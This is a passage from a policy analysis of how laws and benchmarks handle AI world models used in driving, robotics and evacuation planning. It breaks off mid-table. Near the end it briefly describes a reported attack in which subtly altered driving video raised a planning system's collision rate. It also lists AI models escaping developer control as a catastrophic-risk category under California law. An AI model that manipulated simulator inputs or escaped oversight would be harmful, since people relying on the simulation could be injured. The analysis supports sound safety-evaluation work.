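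C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens, the small pieces into which developers cut text, images or video. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a threshold of 10²³ operations, which the Commission associates with a model of a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. By the formula, such a model would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

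Suppose the start-up's driving simulator has two billion parameters and learned from a trillion tokens of road video. Its training took 6 × (2 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²² operations. That is 12% of the European threshold and 0.012% of the Californian one, yet several makes of car might rely on the simulator.

The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. Size thresholds make sense for dangers that grow with a model's abilities, such as help with building weapons. But a simulator is dangerous when it is wrong, and a size threshold may exempt the simulators most likely to be wrong. Wayve found that its own generative world model improved with more data and computing power. If that holds for other world models, a smaller, cheaper one is more likely to simulate a wet road incorrectly.

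Training compute also doesn't show when a model becomes physically dangerous. V-JEPA 2 needed only 62 hours of robot data to learn to plan a robot arm's movements. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that, under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A firm that turned a large video generator into a robot controller would probably use far less. The exemption makes sense for adapting a chatbot to a new language, but it was not designed for robots.

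Revenue indicates which companies can afford to comply. A threshold of $500 million spares start-ups a burden that might put them out of business, but it also exempts the makers of many specialised simulators. World Labs raised $1 billion in February 2026, but investment does not count as revenue.

### Functional class

Classifying systems as renderers, simulators and planners helps a rule serve its purpose, since a planner can hurt people in ways a renderer cannot. But Zhang and colleagues advise against writing these classes into law, because thresholds set for each class are "easily gamed or outgrown". They want safeguards to depend on the context in which a system is used.

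The brief gives no example of gaming, but suppose a law requires validation of any system that outputs the geometry and physics of a scene. The start-up could avoid validation by removing that output, selling only video and calling its product a renderer. The carmaker's engineers could then use other software to recover the distances from the video. The simulation of the wet road would be just as wrong, but the law would not require anyone to check it.

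Research models that learn appearance, dynamics and control together would fall into all three functional classes, so their developers would have to comply with three sets of thresholds or argue about which one applied. A product can also move between classes without any change to the software. If a robotics company starts using a game-world generator to test its machines, a functional rule would still exempt the generator as a renderer. Conversely, a studio that uses a physically accurate simulator to animate a car chase would have to validate the simulator's tyre friction for no good reason.

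An inspector should consider a system's function, as well as its architecture, when deciding how to test it. In the brief's scheme, people can judge a renderer for concept art by how its output looks, but a simulator for infrastructure needs correct geometry and physics, and a robot's planner needs repeated trials in varied real conditions. An inspector who understands the product can make these distinctions without a legal definition of "renderer".

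### Intended use

A rule based on how a system is used still applies when the system's architecture or marketing changes. Under such a rule, a carmaker that offers simulation results as evidence has to validate its simulator, whether the simulator outputs video or geometry. Someone using the same simulator to make a film does not have to validate it.

Its main weakness is that a developer may not know every downstream use. For example, a company might release a world model for architects, and a supplier of braking systems might download it to generate wet roads. The developer never intended that use and may not hear of it. If the law places the whole duty on the developer, the developer must either validate the model for every possible purpose, which is impossible, or prohibit all but a few. The supplier could bear the whole duty instead, but it may lack the training data and test results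 needed to validate the model.

EU law offers a partial answer. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that gives an existing AI system a new, high-risk purpose becomes its legal provider and takes over the provider's duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, specifies the help that the original provider owes the new one, including adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. The original provider does not have to foresee the new use, but must cooperate once somebody adopts it.

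The same article contains a large exception, which frees an original provider from giving this help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. It is fair to let a developer refuse a use it considers unsafe, but such a statement is easy to add, and a cautious legal department will add it to every licence. The braking supplier would then have to validate the model without the developer's information. A better exception would require the developer to take a reasonable step to prevent the excluded use, or at least to disclose known faults to anyone who asks.

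The word "intended" also leaves room for evasion, because the seller writes the product description. A robot maker could describe its planner as a tool for efficiency and not mention the people working around the robot. The 2026 amendments deal with this fairly well. They exclude AI used solely for convenience, automation or performance from the definition of a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The draft rule at the start of this section similarly depends on the effects of the system's conclusions rather than on the seller's description.

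A harder problem is that regulators don't always know when a model is being used. A carmaker seeking certification has to send its simulation results to an authority, and a robot maker has to declare that its product meets safety law. But a city can consult a model about evacuation routes without filing anything, and the first outsiders to find out may be the residents who follow those routes. To cover such uses, legislators would need to add a duty to register the model or publicly disclose that officials rely on it.

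These objections are reasons to add a duty on developers to a use rule. The company that relies on a learned environment should have to show that it is valid for the purpose, and the developer should have to supply the information needed to show this. A size threshold could reasonably determine which developers must prepare that information in advance, as one already does for general-purpose models under EU law, but it should not determine whose simulations need checking.

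### What current laws reach

Existing AI laws use all of these triggers except a pure architecture rule, and none of them was written with world models in mind. They give the following results when applied to the four systems.

| System | California, New York and Illinois | China's labelling rules | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game-world generator | Developer covered because of its size | Covered | Covered as a general-purpose model |
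| Driving simulator for certification | Missed | Missed if used in-house | Almost entirely missed |
| Planner in a warehouse robot | Missed | Missed | Covered through machinery law by August 2028, if it affects safety |
| City model for evacuation plans | Only the supplier of the language model | Missed if used in-house | Covered for some live uses, probably not for advance planning |

Vehicle approval rules have their own provisions on simulation, so the gap in the second row is smaller than it looks. AI law still provides the least coverage for the use that prompted the argument for checking learned environments.

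### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", which are broadly capable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act*, in November 2026, that the state had opened registration for large frontier developers, again those with revenue above $500 million. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois' SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to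 Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

An audit requirement may do little for world models, because these laws were written for other kinds of harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A bad evacuation route could do that, but the incident must also arise in one of a few ways, such as help with making a biological weapon, a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. If a commander sends cars towards a fire because the model had a road in the wrong place, the incident fits none of these descriptions.

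The large company that sells the game-world generator therefore has to publish a safety framework, but California's definition does not lead it to examine the physics of its worlds. The supplier of the city's language model is in the same position. The start-up and the robot maker are too small to be covered, and their models are too specialised. To reach them, a state could lower its thresholds, but it would then cover hundreds of harmless small models and still ask their developers to address bioweapons risks.

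### Chinese rules

China's main rules for generated content depend on the type of output and on whether a company offers it as an online service. The measures on labelling synthetic content, in force since September 2025, cover text, images, audio, video and, unusually, "virtual scenes". A provider must put a visible notice on the opening screen of a generated scene and a hidden label in the file's metadata. China's earlier rules on "deep synthesis" already covered three-dimensional reconstruction and digital simulation.

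A player who opens a generated game world in China must therefore be told that it is artificial. An engineer using a car company's internal driving simulator already knows this, but needs to find out whether the simulated roads are slippery enough to match real ones, which no label can convey. The labelling rules regulate content, and they help only when the danger is that someone will mistake a simulation for a recording.

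For embodied AI, China has relied more on industrial policy. According to Zhang and colleagues, its latest Five-Year Plan names embodied intelligence as a strategic industry, and the state funds both the industry and shared data for it. The effort also includes technical standards for humanoid robots. None of this creates a general duty to validate the environment in which a warehouse robot was trained, but Beijing could easily introduce one through state-funded data centres and standards bodies.

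### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act combines a size test for general-purpose models with a use test for high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The game-world generator meets both conditions. Its developer must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and protect it from attack. The Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since 2 August 2026. Generated video must also carry a machine-readable mark, though systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply with this rule.

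The condition about text can make a simulator's coverage depend on whether it accepts typed prompts. A driving model that turns camera recordings and steering commands into new video falls outside the test, however large it is, because it does not generate anything from text. It may fall inside if the developer adds a box where an engineer can type "heavy rain at dusk". The guidelines limit this effect by excluding models that can do only a narrow set of tasks. Their examples include a model of weather or physical systems trained with 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold. This is a reasonable way to define "general-purpose", but it exempts specialised simulators for the same quality that would lead a carmaker to use them as evidence.

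The Act's high-risk rules do not cover the driving simulator either. They apply to an AI system that is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and a simulator in a test laboratory is neither. In any case, vehicles are among the products listed in Section B of Annex I, for which the industry's own law replaces nearly all the Act's requirements.

In July the amendments moved machinery, including industrial robots, into that group. To preserve the protection, the Commission must write the Act's high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation through secondary legislation that applies by 2 August 2028, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly, so robots will be subject to it for up to about eighteen months before the AI requirements apply.

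Whether the warehouse planner is covered depends on the robot's design. If the planner only chooses which parcel to lift, and a separate laser scanner stops the arm whenever somebody comes near, a planning error may only delay a parcel. If the planner itself has to keep the arm away from people, it counts as a safety component because its failure would endanger them. The planner in the first design could still be covered if a badly gripped parcel might fall on someone.

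The transfer to machinery law could make it harder for robot makers to get information about the world models they use. The amended Article 25 requires companies that supply models, tools or services used in a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and access they will provide. A world model used to train a robot could plausibly count as such a tool. But the provisions that the Commission must carry over into machinery law are the requirements for high-risk systems and the articles on quality management, logs, monitoring and incidents, and Article 25 is not among them. Unless the Commission finds another way to include the duty, a robot maker will have to bargain for information that the maker of an AI-based medical device can demand by law.

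The city model could fall under the Act's list of high-risk uses, which applies whatever the product. The list includes safety components used to manage road traffic, and systems that dispatch emergency services or prioritize calls. It probably covers a fire commander who uses the model to reroute crews during a fire. It probably doesn't cover a planning office that uses the same model to draw up evacuation routes months in advance, although a mistake in the plan could harm just as many people. The duties for listed uses apply from 2 December 2027, but systems that public authorities already use have until 2 August 2030 unless their design changes significantly.

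The lack of standards explains much of the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. A city that wanted to prepare early would find no European standard under the Act for how closely a model of its roads must match the real ones.

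The omission of evacuation planning is easier to fix than the others. Article 7 of the Act lets the Commission add high-risk uses without new legislation, provided they fall within areas already on the list and pose comparable risks. Emergency response arguably counts as a listed area, since the list already includes emergency dispatching. Policymakers could better address the driving simulator through vehicle law, under which an authority already receives the simulation results and can refuse them.

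## Measuring how well a simulated environment matches reality

A vehicle authority that refuses a manufacturer's simulation results needs grounds for doing so. The robot arm that taps a cup across a table illustrates what there is to check:

- Objects should persist. If the camera turns away and back, the cup is still on the table and in the same place.
- Events should be physically plausible. A cup pushed over the edge falls, and it doesn't sink through the table.
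- Actions should have the right effects. A harder tap moves the cup further, and by the right distance.
- All this should hold in rare conditions, such as a wet table or a cup full to the brim.
- Results should carry over. If a controller knocks one cup in ten off the simulated table, it should knock about one in ten off a real one.

An inspector can check the first two by watching a video. To check the third, the inspector has to run the model at least twice from the same starting point with different actions, and know what each action would really have done. The last check needs a real robot. Research has concentrated on the easier checks. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field and found that many benchmarks mostly grade the generated video itself.

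Which checks matter most depends on the model's function. Suppose a robot arm is tapping a cup that will fall on the sixth tap. People look at a renderer's output, so the cup has to persist and fall believably, but it hardly matters if it falls on the seventh tap instead. Other programs compute with a simulator's output, so the number of taps has to be right, and a blurred simulation that drops the cup on the sixth tap is better than a sharp one that drops it on the seventh. A planner should be tested on whether the real arm stops tapping before the cup falls. V-JEPA 2 can't be tested on image quality because it doesn't generate images.

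A world model's good performance in one use is also weak evidence that it will perform well in another. A planner can succeed with a mediocre model because camera images keep correcting the model's predictions, whereas a simulator runs without those corrections.

### Realistic pictures and correct physics

The best-known test of physical accuracy is Physics-IQ, introduced in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025). The researchers filmed 66 small experiments from three angles, including one in which a rubber duck interrupts a row of falling dominoes. Each video model received up to three seconds of the film, or a single frame, usually with a written description, and had to generate the next five seconds. Because real dominoes never fall in exactly the same way, the researchers filmed every experiment twice and defined the agreement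 between the two takes as a score of 100.

The score combines four measures. The simplest, called spatial intersection over union, compares where movement happens:

IoU = (area where both videos show movement) / (area where at least one does)

If a real ball and a generated ball each sweep across 100 squares of the picture and share 60 of them, the IoU is 60/140, or 0.43. The two real takes averaged 0.68, and the best model averaged 0.20. The other measures cover when the movement happens, how much of it there is, and how much the colours of individual pixels differ.

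The best of the eight models, a version of Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora came last with 10.0, although its videos looked the most real. A language model asked to pick out the generated clip from each pair was right only 55.6 per cent of the time for Sora, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In a convincing but physically wrong clip from another model, Runway's Gen 3, a burning match should have gone out as it entered a glass of water, but a candle appeared from nowhere and the match lit it.

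Motamed and colleagues found a correlation of −0.46 between realism and physical understanding, so the more realistic models did somewhat worse on physics. With only eight models, the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.249), and by the standard approximation the true correlation could lie anywhere between about −0.9 and 0.4. The data therefore don't clearly support their conclusion that realism and physical understanding are unrelated. Sora also lost points for cutting to new camera angles, which is more a failure to follow instructions than a failure of physics. Still, the result makes a strong positive correlation unlikely, and an inspector would need one to judge a model's physics by how realistic its output looks.

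Those scores are now out of date. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) audited the benchmark and corrected 57.6 per cent of its samples. Some prompts were vague or wrong, and some of the reference films contained movement unrelated to the experiment. On the corrected version, six newer models scored between 25 and 35, with xAI's Grok Imagine Video in first place. Models have improved between the two studies, with the best score from a single image rising from 22.8 to 35.4 under the original rules. But even the best models still match real footage far less closely than two real takes match each other.

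The audit's findings about measurement are more useful to a regulator. The corrections reversed the order of 4 of the 15 pairs of models, and the top-ranked model fell to third. Better prompts alone raised the score of Sora 2, the successor to Sora, from 15.7 to 26.5. With the same prompts and scoring each time, Sora 2 scored 40.6 in October 2025, 16.0 in December and 15.7 in April 2026. The October figure comes from a single run, but the April runs differed by only about a point, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. A company can change a model that it hosts online without changing the name. An authority that accepts a test result should therefore record which version produced it, and should not let the vendor alone choose the prompts.

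### What other benchmarks measure

Physics-IQ compares a model's output with real footage, but many other tests depend on a judge's opinion. In *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents*, Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had six scene generators, five for driving and one for robotics, continue real recordings. They rated the results from 1 to 4 on five kinds of fault, and no model averaged above 2.7.

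| Criterion | What counts as a fault | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | A truck has an impossible shape | 2.2–2.6 |
| Consistency over time | A car appears out of the back of a truck | 1.8–2.2 |
| Agreement with the instructions | The prompt asks for an object that never appears | 3.0–3.2 |
| Physical conformity | Traffic lights float in the air | 2.3–3.0 |
| Traffic rules (driving only) | A truck crosses while the signals contradict each other | 1.9–2.7 |

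The models followed instructions fairly well but were bad at keeping objects from disappearing, and this finding, the most useful one, is obscured by the averages. A person who types "heavy rain at dusk" and gets it may trust the rest of the scene more than it deserves. The scores are rough. The judges were AI models, and Baraldi and colleagues acknowledge that human raters remain more reliable. The clips also differed in length, which favours models that generate only a few frames. All six generators date from 2024 or early 2025.

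The same researchers tested systems that generate robot movements and found that the results depended on the measure used. Octo, an open-source robot controller, moved the correct object in 47.9 per cent of familiar tasks but put it in the right place in only 16 per cent. With new instructions, such as placing a cube to the right of a plate instead of on it, Octo moved the correct object 16 per cent of the time and never finished the task. These small changes of wording are far milder than the rare conditions a safety test has to cover.

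Broader benchmarks cover more of the list of checks. *WorldModelBench* (2025) grades generated videos on whether they follow the instruction, make sense and obey physics, using human ratings and an AI judge trained on them. *WorldScore* (2025) has models generate a series of connected scenes along a specified camera path, measures controllability, quality and movement, and gives two overall scores. According to *TeleWorld* (2026), the static score reflects whether a world stays coherent while the camera moves through it, and the dynamic score also reflects how objects move and scenes change. Both benchmarks suit renderers, but a model could do well on either without predicting how far a particular push moves a cup.

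*WorldArena* (2026) scored 14 models on 16 measures of video quality, then tested how well they generated training data for robots, evaluated controllers and planned actions. The models with the best video were not necessarily the most useful. Yu and colleagues found a similar result with RoboWM-Bench, which converts generated videos into robot movements and executes them in a simulator. These results are stronger evidence than the correlation from Physics-IQ because they come from tasks that people want world models for.

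The first version of WorldArena ran its robot tasks in conventional simulators. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), published three months later, adds real robots, touch sensors and a test in which controllers train inside the world model. The training test matters because training a controller inside a world model puts more strain on the model than testing one there, as the example of the skidding car will show.

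Popular benchmarks also become less informative as developers train models to score well on them. WorldModelBench trained a video generator to maximise the scores given by its own AI judge, and reported that the generator improved. Developers have also tuned models for Physics-IQ, which was the subject of a public contest in 2025. Such tuning is a sensible way to do research, but a high score then partly reflects practice on the test.

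### Running robot controllers inside a video model

The most direct way to check whether simulated results hold in reality is a paired trial, in which researchers run the same test once in reality and once in simulation. The simulated run starts from an image of the real scene. The controller chooses a movement, the world model generates what the robot's cameras would record next, and the controller responds to those images. A person or a language model then judges from the video whether the robot completed the task.

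*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that a video model could preserve the ranking of controllers. The model imitated the robot arm's movements very well but had difficulty simulating what happened when the arm touched something.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's robotics team used the company's Veo video generator to compare eight controllers for a two-armed robot on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The whole study included more than 1,600 real trials. In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the controllers accurately but predicted lower success rates than they achieved in reality.

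The team then changed the scenes by laying a coloured cloth on the table, adding small or large soft toys as distractions, or telling the robot to handle an object it had never encountered. The simulator correctly predicted that the toys would matter least and the unfamiliar object most. It was less helpful for choosing between controllers when the object was unfamiliar, because they all did so badly that there was little difference between them.

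They also used the simulator to look for dangerous behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand, and when told to close a laptop, it did so with a pair of scissors in the way. The team rebuilt both scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved the same way. This is probably the best current use of such a simulator in safety work, because a fault that reappears on the real robot is confirmed however crude the simulation was. A search that finds no faults is much weaker evidence of safety. The Veo simulator had trouble with contact between small objects, sometimes made an object appear from nowhere, and ran for only eight seconds at a time, so a search inside it could easily miss a pinched finger or a fault that takes longer to appear.

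### Correct rankings and wrong success rates

A simulator can rank controllers perfectly and still be wrong about all of them. Suppose that five controllers attempt the same task, with these invented results:

| Controller | Real success rate | Simulated success rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 94% | +14 points |
| B | 70% | 88% | +18 points |
| C | 60% | 82% | +22 points |
| D | 50% | 76% | +26 points |
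| E | 40% | 70% | +30 points |

Researchers usually report Spearman's rank correlation, which for n controllers without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

where d is the difference between a controller's real and simulated rank. Here every d is zero, so ρ is 1, the highest possible value. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points lie to a straight line, is also 1, because each simulated rate is exactly 46 points plus 0.6 times the real one. Yet the average error is 22 points. If an authority required a success rate of 85 per cent, controllers A and B would pass in the simulator and neither would pass in reality. Controller A would fail 20 times in 100 instead of the predicted 6.

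A third common measure, mean maximum rank violation, has the same limitation. For each controller, researchers find the ordering mistake that involves the largest real difference in success, then average those differences across all controllers. The result for the table is zero because the simulator ranks every controller correctly. If it had swapped A and B, whose real success rates differ by ten percentage points, the result would be (0.1 + 0.1)/5, or 0.04.

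A developer choosing which version of a controller to keep needs only the ranking, but an authority needs the rate itself, or at least an upper limit on how wrong the simulated rate could be. Statisticians can correct a consistent error with a limited number of real trials, but only if the error stays the same for the next controller.

Papers from the second half of 2026 report very high correlations. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) combines a fast video model with a language model that scores the robot's progress. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes a world model that learned from failures as well as successes. *ProWorld* (2026) adds several camera views and feedback on the robot's joint positions, and *DreamTrue* (2026) further trains a model to follow the robot's actions more faithfully.

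| Study | Controllers and tests | Agreement | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and Ye | General-purpose controllers, several tasks and environments | Pearson 0.989, Spearman 0.970 | Real robots |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Six controllers, 90 sessions each | Pearson 0.983, rank violation 0.002 | Real robots |
| *ProWorld* | Three controllers, four tasks | Pearson 0.95, Spearman 0.94 | Real robots |
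| *DreamTrue* | Four controllers, three tasks, two levels of difficulty | Spearman 0.937, mean error 7.1 points | A conventional simulator |

Only the last row includes the size of the error. The *DreamTrue* results also show where the error comes from. World models tend to turn a missed grasp into a successful one, a fault that *ProWorld* calls an interaction hallucination. In the earlier models that *DreamTrue* used for comparison, the predicted success rate was roughly 0.919 times the true rate plus 8.7 percentage points. A controller that succeeds 10 per cent of the time would therefore score about 18 per cent, and one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time would score about 91 per cent. The simulator overestimates success most for the worst controllers, which an authority most needs to identify.

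The extra training reduced the mean error from 12.9 to 7.1 points. The average bias fell to less than half a point, but only because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, so the estimate for any particular robot could still be well off. Inspectors also cannot assume that simulators always overestimate performance, since Google DeepMind's underestimated it.

A high correlation can also depend heavily on the choice of tests. Almost any simulator can rank an expert above a beginner, and some of the agreement in the *ProWorld* study may come from predicting that certain tasks are harder than others. In the experiment with six controllers, the world model received the first image and each controller's full sequence of actions, so the controllers never had to react to generated images. This tests whether the model can predict which movements will work, but it is probably easier than a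 full paired trial, in which one wrong image can lead the controller to make a wrong movement.

*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, points out that a simulator tuned on familiar controllers may misrank a new one that enters unfamiliar situations or exploits a flaw in the model. This is a problem for regulators because a manufacturer seeking approval will usually have a new controller.

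### A ladder of evidence

Yu and colleagues sort all these tests into eight levels. Higher levels give more direct evidence that a model is good enough to base decisions on. The right-hand column applies each level to the car that learned to brake in simulated rain.

| Level | Question | For the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| L0: visual plausibility | Does the video look real? | The rain looks like rain |
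| L1: prediction of recordings | Does the model predict recordings it hasn't seen? | A recorded drive continues as it did in reality |
| L2: agreement with instructions | Does the scene match the request? | A request for a wet motorway produces one |
| L3: physical plausibility | Does the scene obey basic physics and geometry? | Cars don't float or pass through each other |
| L4: response to actions | Do different actions have the correct effects? | Harder braking shortens the stop by the right amount |
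| L5: outcomes | Does the model predict success and failure? | It predicts whether the car hits the obstacle |
| L6: evaluation of controllers | Do simulated results agree with real ones? | It ranks five driving programs as a track test does |
| L7: better decisions | Does using the model improve results in reality? | A car trained in it brakes more safely on a real road |

The important step is from L3 to L4. Up to L3, a model can do well by producing likely videos. Drivers usually slow down in the rain, so a model that always shows the car slowing down in the rain, whatever the controller commands, will match most recordings. At L4, the model has to show correctly what happens when the car does something drivers rarely do. Because of the action-coverage gap, recordings alone are often not enough to check this, so somebody has to carry out the action and measure the result. In models trained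 on ordinary video, even the actions are guesses made by another program.

Yu and colleagues advise against letting high marks on lower levels offset failure on higher ones. They suggest pass marks for L4, L5 and L6, with a model that fails any of them scoring zero overall. Their example for robots handling objects on a table requires a calibration error of at most 0.15, meaning that predicted success rates differ from real ones by at most 15 percentage points on average. The simulator must also rank at least 75 per cent of pairs of controllers correctly. The invented simulator with five controllers would pass on ranking and fail on calibration. These pass marks are illustrative and would be far too lax for safety, because a simulator could rank two of ten pairs wrongly and still pass on ranking.

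L6 has a limit that matters for the skidding car. Suppose researchers validate its world model with cautious controllers that drive at 50 km/h. The cars stop within 16 metres in the model and 25 metres on the road, so in every trial they avoid an obstacle 40 metres ahead in both. Then a manufacturer trains a new controller inside the model. Training rewards speed, so the controller learns to drive at 78 km/h, which is safe only in the model. The model underestimated stopping distances from the start, but this didn't change the outcome until training in the model led a controller to drive faster.

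Researchers in reinforcement learning have known about this effect for years. Yu and colleagues propose to measure it as an exploitability gap:

gap = J_model(π*) − J_real(π*)

where π* is a controller optimised inside the model and J is its average performance, such as the share of obstacles it avoids. For the cautious cars the difference between model and reality is zero. For the trained car, facing obstacles that come into view 40 metres ahead, it is as large as it can be. Of roughly forty papers in the survey that use world models for robots or decisions, about a dozen reported how well the model ranked controllers, and essentially none reported this gap. An authority assessing a machine that trained in simulation should ask for it first.

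The ladder also has practical limits. Its upper levels require many real trials, and rankings are unstable when controllers are few or similar. As a minimum for real robots, Yu and colleagues suggest a few tasks with carefully matched starting positions, three to five controllers of clearly different strength, and a check on whether the model's highest-rated plans work when a robot carries them out. They admit that this is much weaker than the full programme. They also recommend measuring whether a model can signal when its predictions are uncertain, which would be especially valuable in rare conditions that no set of tests can cover completely. If a simulator reliably flagged an emergency stop at 78 km/h as unlike anything in its training data, engineers would know to test that stop on a track.

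Anyone who reports a result on the ladder should also state what it applies to. Yu and colleagues call this statement a decision contract. It specifies the tasks, the type of controller, the form of the actions, the length of the simulation and how the results will be used. A simulator that is good enough to compare grasping programs over eight seconds might be useless for estimating injuries over an hour.

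### Manipulated inputs

All these tests assume that nobody has interfered with the model. *When World Models Dream Wrong* (2026) reports the attack that Tran described, in which altered driving video still looked normal. The attack raised the error in a planning system's chosen paths by 13.8 per cent and its collision rate by 26.7 per cent. The figure of roughly 20 per cent comes from these two results.

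The absolute increase in collisions was small, from 0.15 to 0.19 per cent, or 4 more in 10,000. The researchers also scored the planned paths without having a vehicle drive them, so the figures can't be read as accident rates. The result matters mainly because an inspector who looked only at image quality would have had no reason to object to the altered video. Video from the more advanced of two generators did more damage to the detection systems trained on it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, warns that ordinary faults can spread in the same way.

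A validation result therefore holds only while the simulator's maps, sensor data and other inputs remain trustworthy. Someone who validated a simulator in March needs to know that this is still true before relying on the result in June.

### Whether any benchmark is enough for approval

The evidence supports the view of Zhang and colleagues that no benchmark is yet adequate for approving a world model for safety-critical use. On Physics-IQ, the leading models score about a third as high as real footage, and correcting the prompts and reference videos changes their ranking. There is also no agreement on what to measure. *WorldFoundry* (2026), a project to bring evaluation tools into one framework, notes that different protocols require different evidence. *AxE* (2026) lists benchmarks for following instructions, controlling a camera, interacting over several turns and handling objects with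 a robot, so a developer can pick whichever suits its model. *From Generation to Simulation* notes that shared benchmarks made progress in language processing easier to track, but doubts that one measure could cover tasks as different as video prediction and robot control.

The best argument against the claim comes from the paired trials published since July. Correlations of 0.98 with real robots are high enough to justify using a simulator to choose which controllers to test on real robots, but not to justify approval. The trials measured how often robots completed tasks, while an authority needs to know how often they hurt people, and an experiment with a few hundred attempts will contain few injuries or none.

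Approval does not have to wait for a better benchmark. A benchmark consists of fixed tasks, and a simulator could score 95 on all of them and still simulate wet roads incorrectly if none of the tasks included one. Reference measurements might be the most useful part of the evaluation methods that Zhang and colleagues want the US standards institute, NIST, to develop. If NIST published the stopping distances of known cars on surfaces of known friction, at speeds well above those people normally drive in the rain, any authority could require a simulator to reproduce them before considering the manufacturer's other results.

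## Checking simulation that is offered as safety evidence

Vehicle authorities in the European Union already have a procedure for checking a manufacturer's simulator. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Part 4 of its Annex III covers the virtual toolchain, the set of simulation tools a manufacturer uses to produce evidence about a vehicle. Before simulated tests can count, the authority carries out a credibility assessment, which checks whether the simulation is sound enough to serve as evidence for a stated purpose.

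The regulation covers vehicles that work in a fixed area, vehicles that run a fixed route between two hubs, and self-parking cars. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended it in March 2026, mainly to prepare for large numbers of self-parking cars, but left Part 4 unchanged. Part 4 applies to "any simulation model or virtual toolchain" that helps to validate an automated driving system. Part 4 therefore covers learned simulators, though many of its duties make most sense for simulators that engineers build from equations.

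*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) suggests ways for manufacturers to meet these duties. The guide comes from the Commission's research centre but is not binding. For Part 4, it borrows heavily from NASA, which developed a scale for grading simulations after the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

### What makes a simulation credible

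Part 4 divides credibility into five properties:

- **Capability** is what the simulation can do, and what risks come with using it.
- **Accuracy** is how well it reproduces measured data.
- **Correctness** is whether its data and algorithms are sound and robust.
- **Usability** is how much training and experience its users need.
- **Fitness for purpose** is whether it suits the assessment and the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the vehicle is designed to work.

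A simulator can do well on one property and badly on another. A simulator that predicts stopping distances on dry roads to the centimetre is accurate, but it isn't fit for assessing a shuttle service in Bergen, where it rains most days. The assessment therefore defines an "envelope" of uses, and the authority accepts the simulator's results only for those uses.

### The procedure step by step

Suppose a manufacturer wants to use simulation to show that its driverless shuttle can stop within 40 metres on a wet road. Its engineers have built a conventional simulator with separate models of the tyres, brakes, cameras and traffic.

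Manufacturers begin by describing the toolchain, the purpose of the test, their assumptions and the simulator's known limits. They must also state how closely simulated and real results have to agree, and justify that tolerance. The regulation sets no figure, so the manufacturer proposes one and the authority decides whether the reasons are good enough. Ciuffo and colleagues consider it practically impossible to set meaningful thresholds for every kind of simulator.

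The criticality assessment then determines how much scrutiny each tool needs, based on how badly people could be hurt if the simulation were wrong and how far its results influence the vehicle. Some tools need the full credibility assessment, some need none, and the assessor decides about the rest. The guide adapts a NASA scale to rate this influence. Influence is negligible when there are ample test data from the real system in its real environment. It is "controlling" when there are no data from the real system or a similar one, and no other model to compare the simulation with. A wet-road simulator that replaces all track tests would be close to the top of the scale, and an error could kill someone, so it would need the full assessment.

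Much of the file consists of records. The manufacturer must keep every version of the simulator that produced data for certification and be able to trace each result to its version. It must document the training of the people who validate and use the simulator, although the authority cannot substitute its own judgement of their competence for the manufacturer's. Under "data pedigree", the manufacturer records which data it used to validate the models, how good the data are, and how it used them to fit parameters such as friction. It must also explain why it trusts any part of the toolchain supplied by an outside company.

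Verification checks whether the program solves its own equations correctly. A simple simulator of a braking vehicle advances in short time steps and treats the speed as constant within each step, so it slightly overestimates the stopping distance. For a stop from 64 km/h with a friction coefficient of 0.4, the exact formula v²/2μg gives 40.3 metres.

| Length of time step | Simulated stopping distance |
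|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 41.2 m |
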